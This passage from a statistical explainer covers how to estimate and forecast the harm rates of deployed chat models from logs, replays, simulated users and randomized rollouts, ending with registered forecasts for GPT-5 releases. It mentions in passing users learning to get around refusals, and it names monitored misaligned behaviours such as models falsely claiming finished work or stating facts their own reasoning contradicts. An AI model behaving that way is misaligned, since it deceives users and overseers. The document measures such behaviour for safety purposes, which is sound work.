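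$$P(\text{harm} \mid m,s) = \sum_v P(\text{harm} \mid m,s,v)\,P(v \mid m,s).$$

In a randomized trial with real people, the last factor would be $P(v \mid s)$, because random assignment doesn't change who people are, but in the simulation that factor can depend on the model.

To separate the drift from the true effect, let $\mu_{m,m'}$ be the harm rate when model $m$ talks to the kind of user that model $m'$ brings out. Lin and colleagues' decomposition can then be written as

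$$\underbrace{\mu_{X,X}-\mu_{Y,Y}}_{\text{observed}} = \underbrace{\tfrac12\big[(\mu_{X,X}-\mu_{Y,X})+(\mu_{X,Y}-\mu_{Y,Y})\big]}_{\text{true effect}} + \underbrace{\tfrac12\big[(\mu_{X,X}-\mu_{X,Y})+(\mu_{Y,X}-\mu_{Y,Y})\big]}_{\text{bias from drift}}.$$

The first bracket changes the model and holds the users fixed, while the second does the reverse. Suppose models X and Y both harm 10% of vulnerable users and 1% of the rest, so the true effect is zero. If 30% of the simulated users become vulnerable when they talk to X but only 10% when they talk to Y, the observed harm rates are 3.7% and 1.9%, and X appears nearly twice as harmful as Y.

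Lin and colleagues detect drift with negative controls, here questions about traits that no conversation should change, such as race or citizenship. They ask the simulated users these questions after the conversation and compare the answers between the two arms, using the total variation distance:

$$\text{TVD} = \tfrac12 \sum_z \big|P(z \mid m{=}1,s) - P(z \mid m{=}0,s)\big|.$$

If 50% of the simulated users in one arm say they are citizens and 70% in the other do, the distance is 0.2. The estimated distance is almost never zero, because small samples differ by chance. For a question that splits users evenly, chance alone produces an average distance of about 0.10 with 30 simulations per arm and about 0.25 with five.

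Lin and colleagues tested six language models as simulated users, initially specifying only age and sex. In one setting, the users read a statement for or against making border enforcement a priority and then gave their own view. In two others, the users talked to an agent instructed to praise or criticize a book or movie, then rated how likely they were to read or watch it. Five of the models were tested with 100 personas and 30 trials per persona, but the sixth, Gemini 3 Flash, was tested with only ten personas and five trials per persona, so chance would inflate its distances most.

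Lin and colleagues report substantial drift across models and settings. In the movie conversations, GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-3-4B drifted very little. Lin and colleagues had expected these two models to be the worst at inferring a person from context, so the result fits their explanation that drift comes from a model's skill at filling gaps. It also suggests that a stronger simulator may not fix the problem. However, Gemma-3-4B drifted more than any other model in the survey setting.

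They try to reduce drift by fixing more of the user's traits in advance. After a round of conversations, they ask the simulated users about further traits, pick one set of answers at random from either arm, and add it to the persona in both arms. They then restart the conversations and repeat the process, adding two traits each time. In the survey setting, this eventually reduced drift, but for several models the first traits added, such as income and education, increased it. Questions closely related to the topic worked better. In the conversations with an agent, the method helped many models but had little effect on others, mainly GPT-OSS-20B.

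The estimated effect of the agent or statement changed during the first few rounds and then settled, which suggests that drift had distorted the original estimates, though a stable estimate may still be biased. Lin and colleagues also found that some negative controls barely differed between arms even while the estimated effect was changing, so a small difference does not prove that the users are the same.

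A replay gives the simulator a real prefix, which usually reveals far more about the user than age and sex. This may leave less room for drift, although the mixed results with extra traits make that uncertain. In the painkiller example, an evaluator could ask each simulated user, after its conversation with X or Y, whether it takes blood thinners. If the answers differ between the arms, the evaluator can write the same answer into both personas and rerun the conversations. This removes one difference between the arms, but it doesn't show whether real users would have reacted the same way.

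### People learn how to use a new model

People also change their behavior between conversations. Once they discover that a new model can follow long instructions, they may write longer ones, and old logs don't contain those prompts. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, measured this effect by replaying prompts between two image generators.

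Jahani and colleagues asked 1,893 people to reproduce a target picture as closely as possible in at least ten attempts. Each person used DALL-E 2, the newer DALL-E 3, or a version of DALL-E 3 in which another model silently rewrote the prompts. Participants didn't know which version they had. For each prompt, the researchers generated ten images and averaged their similarity to the target, on a scale where identical images score 1.

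DALL-E 3 users scored 0.0164 higher than DALL-E 2 users, or about 0.19 standard deviations. They also wrote prompts that were 24% longer on average. To find out how much of the gain came from the model, Jahani and colleagues ran the DALL-E 2 users' prompts on DALL-E 3. If $S(M,p)$ is the average score of model $M$ on prompts $p$, and $p_2$ and $p_3$ are the prompts written by the two groups, the gain splits as follows:

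$$\underbrace{S(3,p_3)-S(2,p_2)}_{0.0164} = \underbrace{S(3,p_2)-S(2,p_2)}_{0.0084} + \underbrace{S(3,p_3)-S(3,p_2)}_{0.0079}.$$

The better model accounted for about 51% of the gain, and the users' changed prompts accounted for the rest. An evaluator with only the old prompts would have predicted about half of the gain.

The longer prompts helped only with the newer model. On DALL-E 2, the prompts written for DALL-E 3 scored 0.0020 higher than those written for DALL-E 2, a difference that chance could easily explain. Replaying the prompts on the old model therefore would not have shown how much they would help on the new one. Automatic rewriting was also no substitute for the users' own changes, since it removed 58% of DALL-E 3's advantage, often because the rewriting model added irrelevant details or changed the meaning.

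The even split is uncertain. The effect of changed prompts had a p-value of 0.024, which implies a 95% interval of very roughly 0.001 to 0.015, so adaptation might account for a small part of the gain or most of it. The experiment also measured image quality during a single session of up to 25 minutes, with a bonus for the best results, so its results don't show how much adaptation would change a harm rate in a chat service, or in which direction. People might learn to give a medical assistant more of the details it needs, or they might learn which phrasings get around its refusals.

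A developer could measure the effect on harm by copying the design, assigning X or Y to users at random for a month and then replaying both groups' prompts on X. Any difference beyond chance would come from how the two groups had learned to use their models. But this requires giving X to real users, so the developer could do it only during a limited release.

### Outcomes that a grader cannot read

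Suppose an insurer runs a medical chat assistant and can link its log to hospital records. The linked log then shows whether a patient was injured after following Y's advice. The evaluator can generate X's advice for the same patient, but cannot observe whether the patient would have been injured after following it.

Logged medical outcomes also depend on how people responded to the old system. In *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity*, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues describe how a high-risk prediction makes clinicians more likely to give preventive treatment, which changes the outcome the model was predicting. If an old model warned of sepsis and prompt antibiotics prevented it, the log records a patient who stayed well. A new model that gives no warning would look correct about this patient, although she might have become seriously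 ill without the antibiotics.

Off-policy evaluation is a family of methods for estimating how a new decision rule would have performed from records made under an old one. The simplest method is matching, which keeps only the cases where both rules give the same output and uses their recorded outcomes. Another is importance weighting, which Bottou and colleagues used on their advertising logs. If $a_i$ is the logged output for case $i$ and $o_i$ is 1 when an injury followed, the estimated injury rate under X is

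$$\hat v_X = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,o_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{X(a_i \mid h_i)}{Y(a_i \mid h_i)}.$$

For example, suppose Y randomly tells patients with certain symptoms to see a doctor half of the time, and X would do so 80% of the time. Logged cases in which Y recommended a visit get a weight of 1.6, and the others get 0.4. The weighted log then has the mix of recommendations that X would have produced. This works only if Y had some chance of giving every output that X might give.

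### Why long answers rarely match

Both methods break down when the output is a long piece of text. Suppose that, as long as two models have written the same answer so far, they choose the same next token (a word or part of a word) 98% of the time. The chance that they write the same 200-token answer is

$$0.98^{200} \approx 0.018.$$

Of 100,000 logged answers, only about 1,800 would match. If 20 in 100,000 answers are followed by an injury, the matches would include 0.35 injuries on average. For a 1,000-token answer, the chance of a match is about two in a billion. The matches would also be unrepresentative, since the answers most likely to match are short or formulaic, like "You're welcome" or a standard refusal.

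Importance weighting doesn't need an exact match, but the weight for an answer is the product of the ratios for all its tokens, so small differences multiply. Suppose the ratio for each token averages 1 with a variance of 0.05, which means that it typically differs from 1 by about 22%. If the ratios are independent, the average squared weight for a 200-token answer is

$$\mathbb{E}[w^2] = 1.05^{200} \approx 17{,}000.$$

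The effective sample size is roughly the number of records divided by this figure, so 100,000 logged answers would carry about as much information as six answers from X. A few records would have very large weights, and the estimate would depend almost entirely on whether an injury followed one of them.

An evaluator can get more matches by grouping answers by meaning, for instance into those that approve a double dose and those that advise against it. This assumes that differences in wording within a group don't affect what the patient does. But a clear warning and a vague one may lead to different decisions, and the log may have too few cases to check whether they do.

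### Reusing trial results for new medical models

Reuse is much more practical when a model gives only a few possible outputs, such as an alert or no alert. *Just Trial Once* (Chen and Oberst, 2025) shows how to evaluate a new version of an alert system using a past trial that randomly assigned different versions to different hospitals. For many patients, the new version would give the same output as one of the versions in the trial.

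They also allow for the effect of trust. A doctor may ignore an alert from a system that often raises false alarms, so the same alert can lead to different care depending on which model produced it. Their method rests on four main assumptions:

- The trial assigned models at random, and a model affects patients only through its output and its overall performance.
- For the same patient and output, a better-performing model never leads to a worse outcome.
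- A neutral output, such as no alert, has the same effect whichever model gives it.
- The outcome has a known minimum and maximum.

If the trial included at least two models, its data can contradict the second and third assumptions. For instance, if these assumptions hold, survival should be the same in both arms among patients for whom neither model raised an alert.

Chen and Oberst illustrate the method with simulated patients in four groups of equal size, ordered by their risk of a disease. The simulated trial has an arm with no alerts, a model that alerts only for the second-highest risk group, and a model that alerts for the two lowest. The new model would alert for all but the highest-risk group. Its overall accuracy, calculated from the simulation's settings, is 47.5%, higher than that of any trial arm. The trial gives these limits on survival under the new model, before allowing for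 sampling error:

| Risk group | New model's output | Trial arms with the same output | Survival under the new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | No alert | All three | 30% |
| Second | Alert | First model | 94% to 100% |
| Third | Alert | Second model | 84% to 100% |
| Lowest | Alert | Second model | 74% to 100% |

For the highest-risk group, the trial gives the exact survival rate because giving no alert is a neutral output. For the other groups, it gives only a lower limit, because the models that raised the same alerts were less accurate and doctors may have trusted them less. Overall survival under the new model must therefore be between about 70% and 83%, which is higher than the 57% in the trial's best arm.

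A second new model, which alerts for the two highest-risk groups, is more accurate, at 62.5%, but its limits are about 36% and 63%, a range entirely below the first model's. Choosing it over the first would have led to more deaths. In the simulation, alerts do little for the highest-risk patients, as might happen if doctors were already watching them closely.

The limits are wide for the second model partly because no trial arm ever raised an alert for the highest-risk group. Chen and Oberst therefore recommend including several different models in a trial, so that later versions are more likely to match one of them. The simulation satisfies their assumptions by design, so it demonstrates the method but doesn't show that the assumptions hold in real hospitals. *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues, 2026) continues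 this work, addressing the problem that hospitals often can't repeat a trial whenever a model changes.

*Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (Nercessian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how to use old trial data to make a new trial smaller. In the design, called BRIDGE, a model picks out high-risk patients, and the trial randomly gives some of them an extra intervention, such as an MRI scan. Some of the patients an updated model would select are already in the old trial, because the old model selected them too. Researchers can reuse those patients' results and recruit only as many new patients as they still need.

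If $c$ is the share of the new model's high-risk patients whom the old model would also have selected, the effect of the intervention among the new model's patients is

$$\Delta = c\,\Delta_{\text{both}} + (1-c)\,\Delta_{\text{new only}}.$$

The old trial can be used to estimate the first effect, but estimating the second requires new patients. To measure $c$ in practice, Nercessian and colleagues ran several breast cancer models on 130,712 mammograms. An earlier model trained to predict cancer had also selected 46.6% of the scans that a model called Mirai rated in the riskiest 5%. A model trained to assess breast density had selected only 2.5% of them. In comparisons for heart disease and sepsis, the overlap ranged from 14.2% to 64.8%. For heart disease, it was again much lower when the two models predicted different things.

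Nercessian and colleagues then calculated the savings for a simulated trial of MRI scans for women whom Mirai rates as high-risk. A conventional trial would need 20,392 women. Researchers could reuse 9,503 records from a completed trial of the earlier model, saving about $2.85 million in scans. These figures come from a sample-size calculation, and nobody has yet shown that such a trial would produce the same result as a conventional one.

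BRIDGE makes a stronger assumption than Chen and Oberst do, which is that patients with the same prediction receive the same care whichever model made it. It also requires the old and new trials to have comparable patients, treatments and ways of measuring outcomes. Nercessian and colleagues give the example of tamoxifen, a drug that can lower the risk of breast cancer. If doctors now offer it to more high-risk women, fewer of these women will develop cancer than in the old trial, and the old results will no longer apply. In their checklist, they therefore ask researchers to compare the patients and protocols of the two trials, and how often clinicians overrode the model.

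A chat service could use the same approach for a safety filter that either passes or blocks each message. If the rest of the service is unchanged and a new filter would make the same decision as the old one on 95% of logged messages, the evaluator can reuse the logged outcomes for those messages. For the other 5%, the log shows only what followed the old filter's decision. The evaluator can't estimate the missing outcomes by comparing blocked messages with passed ones, because the old filter blocked messages that looked dangerous, and the people who sent them may already have been at greater risk.

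## Unmeasured confounding in logged data

If the log records how much danger people were in before a filter acted on their messages, an analyst can compare people who were in similar danger. Otherwise, the confounding is unmeasured, and more data of the same kind won't remove it.

Epidemiologists look for confounding by drawing a causal graph, in which an arrow from A to B means that A affects B. For a chat service, the arrow of interest runs from the model to the harm label. A confounder has arrows to both, which form a backdoor path, a route from model to label that begins with an arrow pointing into the model. This path can make the model and the label correlate even if the model has no effect on harm. Choosing the model at random removes every arrow into it, including arrows from factors nobody has thought of.

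In a replay, the evaluator chooses which model responds. Confounding arises when part of the comparison relies on responses or outcomes from a model that someone or something else chose.

### When users choose their model

Suppose a service offers models Y and X side by side. Both give 100 harmful responses per 100,000 on sensitive turns and 5 per 100,000 on the rest. Sensitive questions make up 10% of Y's traffic but 30% of X's, perhaps because people have heard that X is a better listener. The production rates per 100,000 are then

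$$r(Y) = 0.1 \times 100 + 0.9 \times 5 = 14.5, \qquad r(X) = 0.3 \times 100 + 0.7 \times 5 = 33.5.$$

X looks 2.3 times as harmful as Y, although the two behave identically. In the graph, arrows run from the topic to both the model and the label, but no arrow runs from the model to the label.

With the earlier symbols, the difference between two production rates splits into

$$r(X) - r(Y) = \sum_h D_Y(h)\big[p_X(h) - p_Y(h)\big] + \sum_h \big[D_X(h) - D_Y(h)\big]\,p_X(h).$$

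The first sum is the effect of changing the model on Y's traffic, which is zero here. The second comes from the different mix of contexts and accounts for the whole difference of 19.

Replaying both models on the same prefixes removes the second sum. Both models have a rate of 14.5 on prefixes from Y's log and 33.5 on prefixes from X's log, so the ratio is 1 in each case. The evaluator doesn't need to know which messages are sensitive. But if she replays each model on its own log, she compares r(X→X) = 33.5 with r(Y→Y) = 14.5, and the confounding returns in full.

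An analyst with only production data can try to adjust for topic, but only as accurately as the data record it. Suppose her classifier recognizes half of the sensitive turns, and she reweights both models' traffic so that recognized turns make up 10% of each. Y's rate becomes 19.0 and X's 29.6. The ratio falls from 2.3 to about 1.6 and stays there because X still has more of the sensitive turns that the classifier missed.

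Adjustment can also remove a real effect. If X's warm tone leads people to confide in it, some ordinary chats will have turned sensitive by the tenth message. X has then influenced the topic, so an analyst who compares only tenth messages on the same topic would hide harm that X helped cause. Adjusting for the opening message is safer because the user wrote it before either model had answered.

A service may also choose which model answers a message. If it sends worrying messages to its most careful model, that model can have the highest harm rate, just as intensive care units have more deaths than other wards because their patients are sicker. Doctors call this confounding by indication. When one model replaces another, the release date determines which model answers, so anything else that changed around that date can confound the comparison.

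### Comparing new answers with logged ones

When an evaluator compares candidate model X's replayed answers with model Y's logged ones, topic can't confound the comparison because both models answer the same prefixes. But Y answered in a live setting and X in a rebuilt one, and the setting also affects the label, so it confounds the comparison.

In a hypothetical case, the two models again behave identically. On 5% of turns, the user has told the service in an earlier chat that she takes a blood thinner, and the live model can read this in its memory. Either model gives 10 harmful responses per 100,000 such turns with the memory and 200 without it. On all other turns, the rate is 5 per 100,000. Y's logged rate is therefore 5.25 per 100,000, while X's rate when replayed without the memory is 14.75, almost three times as high.

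Missing files cause the same problem, and so do filters if the log keeps only the answers they let through. Suppose models X and Y each write 50 unsafe answers per 100,000 turns, and the live filter stops 40 of Y's. X, replayed without the filter, then looks five times as harmful as Y does in the log.

No statistical adjustment can separate the effect of the model from the effect of the setting here, because the data contain only replayed answers from X and live answers from Y. Replaying Y supplies one of the two missing combinations of model and setting. In the memory example, Y's replay rate would also be 14.75, and the apparent difference between the models would disappear.

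Neither model has the memory in that replay. This doesn't confound the comparison, because the memory is missing from both arms for every prefix, but it does change the estimand. If $m$ is the missing context and $\varnothing$ stands for its absence, the two quantities are

$$\Delta_{\text{live}} = \sum_{h,m} D_Y(h,m)\big[q_X(h,m) - q_Y(h,m)\big], \qquad \Delta_{\text{replay}} = \sum_h D_Y(h)\big[q_X(h,\varnothing) - q_Y(h,\varnothing)\big].$$

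Suppose X is better than Y at using memory. On the 5% of turns where memory matters, X gives 10 harmful responses per 100,000 such turns when it has the memory and Y gives 100, but both give 200 without it. In service, X would produce 4.5 fewer harmful responses than Y per 100,000 turns overall, but the replay, which lacks the memory, shows no difference. That result is correct for a service without memory, and a randomized trial with the memory switched off would give the same result. Sensitivity analysis for confounding does not help here. The evaluator has to restore the memory or state that the result applies only without it.

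### Harm to people who use AI

A third kind of comparison concerns what happens to people after their interactions. Replay can't show this, and in observational data people choose how much to use a chatbot. Loneliness, for instance, might lead someone to use a chatbot more and also make her more depressed months later.

Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, surveyed 20,847 people in April and May 2025. Of those who used AI daily, 32.0% had at least moderate depressive symptoms, compared with 25.9% of the others. After adjustment for age, gender, education, income and similar factors, daily users had 29% higher odds of these symptoms (odds ratio 1.29, 95% confidence interval 1.15 to 1.46). Social media use did not explain the association. But the survey measured AI use and mood at the same time, so depression leading people to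 use AI more would explain the association equally well. The researchers also could not exclude confounding by earlier psychiatric diagnoses.

The same team addressed timing in *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, *BMJ Mental Health*, May 2026). The study used three survey waves from June 2024 to January 2025. The target trial would assign adults to use generative AI either frequently, meaning several times a week or more, or less often. The study instead grouped people by the use they reported at baseline. The main outcome was the follow-up score, from 0 to 27, on the PHQ-9, a questionnaire about depressive symptoms.

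The baseline sample had 19,099 people, of whom 2,862 (15.0%) were frequent users and 3,109 (16.3%) returned for follow-up. In the main weighted analysis, frequent users' scores changed by 0.18 points less than other people's (95% confidence interval from 0.94 less to 0.59 more). A search across subgroups found no significant evidence that effects differed (p = 0.81).

This is reasonable evidence against a large average effect. The January study found symptoms 1.08 points higher among people who used AI every day than among those who never did. That difference lies outside the new interval, though the two studies defined heavy use differently. HMP Global Learning Network's *US Study Finds No Link Between AI Use and Depression* quotes the researchers as suggesting that confounding may have produced the earlier cross-sectional findings.

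The result is much weaker evidence about rare harm, as they acknowledge. If 1% of frequent users became 10 points more depressed, their average would rise by only 0.1 points, well inside the interval. If frequent users made up the same 15% of those who returned, there were about 470 of them, so 1% would be about five people.

Several routes for bias also remain:

- Psychiatric history, loneliness or a lost job could affect both AI use and later mood, and any such factor that the analysis did not capture can still confound it.
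- Daily users in the January survey had higher incomes and more education than other people. If frequent users have other, unrecorded advantages, these could hide a harmful effect.
- More than four fifths of the participants did not return. If depression kept people away, and did so more in one group than in the other, the comparison is biased.
- Some frequent users had probably started long before baseline, like the existing hormone users in the early heart studies.

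The treatment is also broad. "Frequent use" covers both writing code at work and talking to an AI companion at night, and in the January survey only personal use was associated with more depressive symptoms. The treatment in a replay is much better defined, and the evaluator assigns the arms, so she doesn't have to guess why one person's message went to X and another's to Y. But she learns only which responses the grader labels harmful, not how the people who wrote to the service felt months later.

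### Comparisons whose true difference is zero

Negative controls can reveal unmeasured confounding. Lin and colleagues, who used them to detect drift in simulated users, set two conditions for a good negative control. The treatment must not affect the control, and the control must depend on the same unmeasured factors that could bias the main result.

Same-model replay is a negative control for the setting, but it uses only one model, so it can't show whether two models have different kinds of users.

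One way to check a change in production rates is to look at a harm category that the update could not have affected. Suppose a company changes only its filter for medication advice, and unsafe medication advice falls from 40 to 25 per 100,000. If unsafe exercise advice, which the filter does not cover, falls from 24 to 15 over the same period, the mix of users has probably changed, and the filter may not have caused any of the drop in unsafe medication advice. If unsafe exercise advice stays at 24, the filter is more likely to have caused the drop, provided that the same kinds of people tend to ask about both subjects.

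Lin and colleagues warn that a control only weakly related to the hidden factors can make bias look smaller than it is. The rate of wrong dates in history answers would be a poor control for the filter, because it could stay constant while the medical questions changed completely. The treatment may affect a closely related control, however. If the new filter makes the assistant more cautious about health in general, exercise advice is no longer a valid control.

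Retraining a model can change its behavior in every harm category, so there may be no category left to use as a control. The analyst can instead use something fixed before the model answered, such as the share of opening messages on sensitive topics. In the invented example of user choice, this share would be 10% for Y and 30% for X. This control depends on the classifier working equally well on both models' traffic and on the imbalance showing in the first message.

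A model can also serve as its own control over time. Williams and colleagues found that the harm rate in a typical category varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models. A before-and-after comparison of production rates includes this weekly variation, so a difference of similar size after a release is poor evidence that the new model caused it.

### How strong a hidden factor would have to be

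If an analyst can't rule out a hidden factor, she can calculate how strong it would have to be to produce the observed ratio on its own. Let $RR_{EU}$ be how many times more common the factor is in one arm than in the other, and $RR_{UD}$ how many times it multiplies the risk of harm. *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions* (2015) introduced a bounding factor that combines them:

$$B = \frac{RR_{EU} \times RR_{UD}}{RR_{EU} + RR_{UD} - 1}.$$

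Confounding can inflate a risk ratio by a factor of $B$ at most. The E-value is the strength that both associations would need, if they were equally strong, for $B$ to reach the observed ratio. *Simple yet Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Unmeasured Confounding* (2021) gives the formula, which VanderWeele and Ding published in 2017:

$$E = RR + \sqrt{RR\,(RR - 1)}.$$

For ratios below 1, the analyst first takes the reciprocal. *Outcome-wide longitudinal designs for causal inference* (2018) lists E-values of 1.92 for a ratio of 1.3 and 3.41 for a ratio of 2. For the invented comparison of production rates, the ratio is 33.5/14.5, or 2.31, so

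$$E = 2.31 + \sqrt{2.31 \times 1.31} \approx 4.$$

A hidden factor four times as common among X's turns, and four times as likely to lead to harm, could explain the whole difference.

A confounder can explain the observed ratio even if one of its two associations is weaker than 4, provided the other is strong enough. In the example, sensitive questions are only three times as common in X's traffic, but they carry 20 times the risk. The bounding factor $B$ is therefore (3 × 20)/(3 + 20 − 1), or about 2.7, which is more than enough to explain a ratio of 2.3. However, neither association can be below 2.3, because $B$ is never larger than the smaller of the two.

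Whether an E-value is reassuring depends on how strong the hidden factors in a field tend to be. *Enhancing evidence-based care using trial emulation in electronic health records*, which studied the diabetes drug empagliflozin, reports an E-value of 1.98 and describes a missed confounder of that strength as unlikely. That may be a fair judgment in diabetes research, where doctors know the main risk factors. In chat logs, topic alone can be a very strong factor. In Sharma and colleagues' Claude conversations, moderate or severe potential for distortion was at least eight times as common in chats about relationships and lifestyle as in those about software. An E-value of 4 is therefore not very reassuring if the analyst hasn't adjusted for topic.

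In the January survey on depression, the unadjusted ratio of 32.0% to 25.9% is 1.24, which has an E-value of about 1.8. If people with an earlier psychiatric diagnosis were four times as likely to have at least moderate symptoms, such diagnoses would need to be only about a third more common among daily users to explain the ratio.

The E-value should also allow for chance. If each production rate in the invented case came from 200,000 unrelated turns, the counts would be 29 and 67, and the 95% interval for the ratio would run from about 1.5 to 3.6. The E-value for the lower limit is 2.4, so a much weaker factor could make the result compatible with no difference.

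The E-value can also be used to assess a claim that a new model is no worse than the old one. *A sensitivity analysis for non-inferiority studies with non-randomised data* (2025) applies it to this kind of question. Suppose the two models have equal harm rates in production, and the company would accept a new model that is up to 25% more harmful. Hidden confounding would have to conceal a harm ratio of 1.25 to reach that limit. A confounder could do that if its associations with model choice and with harm were each a risk ratio of about 1.8.

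These calculations make no assumption about the form or number of hidden factors, but they cover only confounding. Biased grading or missing chats can produce a ratio of 2.3 without any confounder. The E-value is also misleading when an evaluator compares replayed answers with logged ones. The live setting is present for all of Y's answers and none of X's, which makes $RR_{EU}$ infinite and $B$ equal to $RR_{UD}$. The live setting then needs to multiply harm by only 2.3 to explain the result, although the E-value formula still gives 4.

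### Bounds on the harm rates

Another approach gives a range for each model's harm rate. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) introduces this kind of sensitivity analysis through worst-case bounds. Suppose X and Y each receive half of the traffic. X's rate on its own half is 33.5 per 100,000, but its rate on Y's half could be anything from 0 to 100%, so its rate over all traffic must lie between about 17 and 50,017 per 100,000. This range requires no assumption about who chose which model, but it is too wide to be useful.

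The marginal sensitivity model narrows the range by limiting how far a hidden factor can affect the choice of model. Let $e(z)$ be the probability that a turn with recorded features $z$ goes to X, and $e(z,u)$ the probability once we also know the hidden factor $u$. The model assumes that

$$\frac{1}{\Lambda} \le \frac{e(z,u)\,/\,[1 - e(z,u)]}{e(z)\,/\,[1 - e(z)]} \le \Lambda.$$

If $\Lambda$ is 1, there is no unmeasured confounding. If it is 2, the hidden factor can at most double or halve the odds that a turn goes to X. By Bayes' rule, X's harm rate on the turns that went to Y must then lie between $1/\Lambda$ and $\Lambda$ times its rate on its own turns. If X received a share $s$ of the traffic, and the analyst has no recorded features to adjust for, X's rate over all traffic lies between

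$$r(X)\left[s + \frac{1-s}{\Lambda}\right] \quad \text{and} \quad r(X)\,\big[s + (1-s)\Lambda\big].$$

The same formula works for Y, with Y's own rate and share. For the invented case with equal shares, leaving sampling error aside, the ranges per 100,000 are:

| Λ | X on all traffic | Y on all traffic | Do the ranges overlap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.5 | 14.5 | No |
| 1.5 | 27.9 to 41.9 | 12.1 to 18.1 | No |
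| 2 | 25.1 to 50.3 | 10.9 to 21.8 | No |
| 3 | 22.3 to 67.0 | 9.7 to 29.0 | Yes |

Both models have a true rate of 24 harmful responses per 100,000 on the combined traffic, and only the last row is consistent with that rate for both. Sensitive turns have three-to-one odds of going to X, so 3 is also the right value of $\Lambda$ here. An analyst who chose 2 would have wrongly concluded that X was more harmful.

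The ranges start to overlap when $\Lambda$ reaches 2.3, well below the E-value of 4. The two numbers measure different things because an E-value limits both how strongly the hidden factor affects harm and how unevenly it is spread between the arms, while the marginal sensitivity model puts no limit on the factor's effect on harm.

The analyst has to choose $\Lambda$ because it can't be estimated from the data. She can get a rough guide by leaving out a recorded factor, such as subscription type, and checking how much this changes the estimated odds of using X. This assumes that unrecorded factors affect the odds no more strongly than the recorded one, which may be optimistic for a chat service, where the most sensitive facts about people are often the least likely to be logged.

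If the ranges overlap at a plausible $\Lambda$, the production data can't show which model is safer. Yang, Gamalo and Fu (2025), in *Integrating RCTs, RWD, and AI/ML*, argue that when key confounders are systematically missing, researchers may have to conclude that a causal claim isn't credible. Their approach ends by giving each analysis an explicit role, such as primary evidence, supporting evidence or description only.

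### A small randomized rollout

A company can avoid these judgments by giving X to a small random group of users and Y to another. Random assignment balances recorded and unrecorded factors across the two groups on average.

Medical experience suggests this check is worth having even when an observational analysis looks sound. *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* compared 106 emulations with matching trials. On average the emulated effect was 0.97 times the trial's (95% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.03), so there was no clear overall bias. But the correlation between the two sets of results was only 0.58, and some pairs differed considerably, so the average agreement is little help to a company that has to decide about one model.

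The rollout should randomly assign users rather than individual chats. Someone who gets a poor answer from X may ask again in a new chat, and if that chat goes to Y, X's failure has affected which chats Y receives. The analyst should also count people in the group they were randomly assigned to, even if they switch. Releasing X first to volunteers, paying subscribers or one country is not a randomized rollout, because those people may differ from other users.

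Random assignment makes the comparison fair, but the company still needs a grader that applies the same standard to both models. It must also assume that users in one group don't influence those in the other. The resulting harm rates apply to the people and weeks in the rollout, so X's rate may change if it attracts new users after launch.

Rare harms also make rollouts large. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% level, each group needs roughly

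$$n \approx \frac{7.84\,\big[r(X) + r(Y)\big]}{\big[r(X) - r(Y)\big]^2}$$

turns, if the turns are unrelated. Detecting a rise from 20 to 40 harmful responses per 100,000 takes about 118,000 turns in each group, and detecting a rise from 20 to 25 takes about 1.4 million. Many turns from the same users would push these numbers up. In the first case, X's group would also receive about 47 harmful responses. A replay exposes nobody to X's answers, so it makes sense to run one first and cancel the rollout if the result is bad.

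The two methods can also be combined to locate an error in the replay. Opening messages from the first chat after assignment come from the same mix of people in both groups, and neither model has influenced them. An evaluator can replay X on the opening messages from Y's group and compare the harm rate with X's live rate on the opening messages from X's own group. A gap too large for chance must then come from a fault in the replay environment or a difference in how the evaluator graded the two sets of answers.

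## How well replay rates matched the rates seen after release

After releasing a candidate model, a company can check its replay forecast by running the same graders on the model's real traffic. Williams and colleagues did this for three releases in OpenAI's GPT-5 series. Their forecasts were usually within a factor of two of the rates seen after release, and they got the direction of most large changes right. But they fixed the forecasts before looking at the outcomes only for GPT-5.4, and for that release replay did no better overall than assuming that rates would not change.

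### Three forecasts and two baselines

The study used 1.3 million conversations from four deployments: about 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and about 700,000 from GPT-5.4. Each model after GPT-5 had a predecessor whose conversations could supply prefixes, so there were three forecasts. Each forecast covered 20 categories. Eleven concern disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and nine concern misaligned behavior, such as falsely claiming to have finished work.

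The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. Such tests are easier to pass because researchers can adjust a method until it reproduces results they already know, so GPT-5.4 is the strictest test.

Williams and colleagues compared replay with two simpler ways of forecasting. The first, the previous-rate baseline, assumes that each harm will be as common under the new model as it was under the old one. The second starts from OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, the difficult test set described earlier, and converts the new model's test score into a rate in real use. For each category, they fitted the line

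$$\log q = \alpha \log x + \beta$$

to the three older models, where $x$ is a model's failure rate on the test and $q$ is its rate in production. They then used GPT-5.4's test score to find its predicted rate on that line. This baseline exists for only nine of the disallowed-content categories. It is also fragile, because a line fitted to three points can tilt a long way if one of them is unusual.

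### How the registered forecast changed

Williams and colleagues registered their forecasts, hypotheses and tests on a public site for research plans on March 6, 2026, before the measurement window of March 12 to 26. They state that they registered before GPT-5.4's release, but also that the window began seven days after release, which would put the release on March 5. Different time zones may explain the discrepancy.

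The researchers then made the replay environment more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20. The categories, measurement window, hypotheses and tests stayed the same. GPT-5.4 had been in use for over six weeks by then, but none of them looked at the outcomes until April 21.

After looking, they found two mistakes, both of which had favored replay. A programming error had made the Challenging Prompts baseline too weak. A copying error had put GPT-5.2's rate of "fabricated facts" at 74 per 100,000 turns instead of 267.7, which made the previous rate look like a much worse guide to GPT-5.4. (A response falls in this category if it presents something as true although the model's own reasoning indicates otherwise.)

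The table gives the p-value for each version of the forecasts. A small value is evidence that replay beat the baseline.

| Version | Against the previous rate | Against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| March 6, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| April 20, before anyone saw the outcomes | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After the corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

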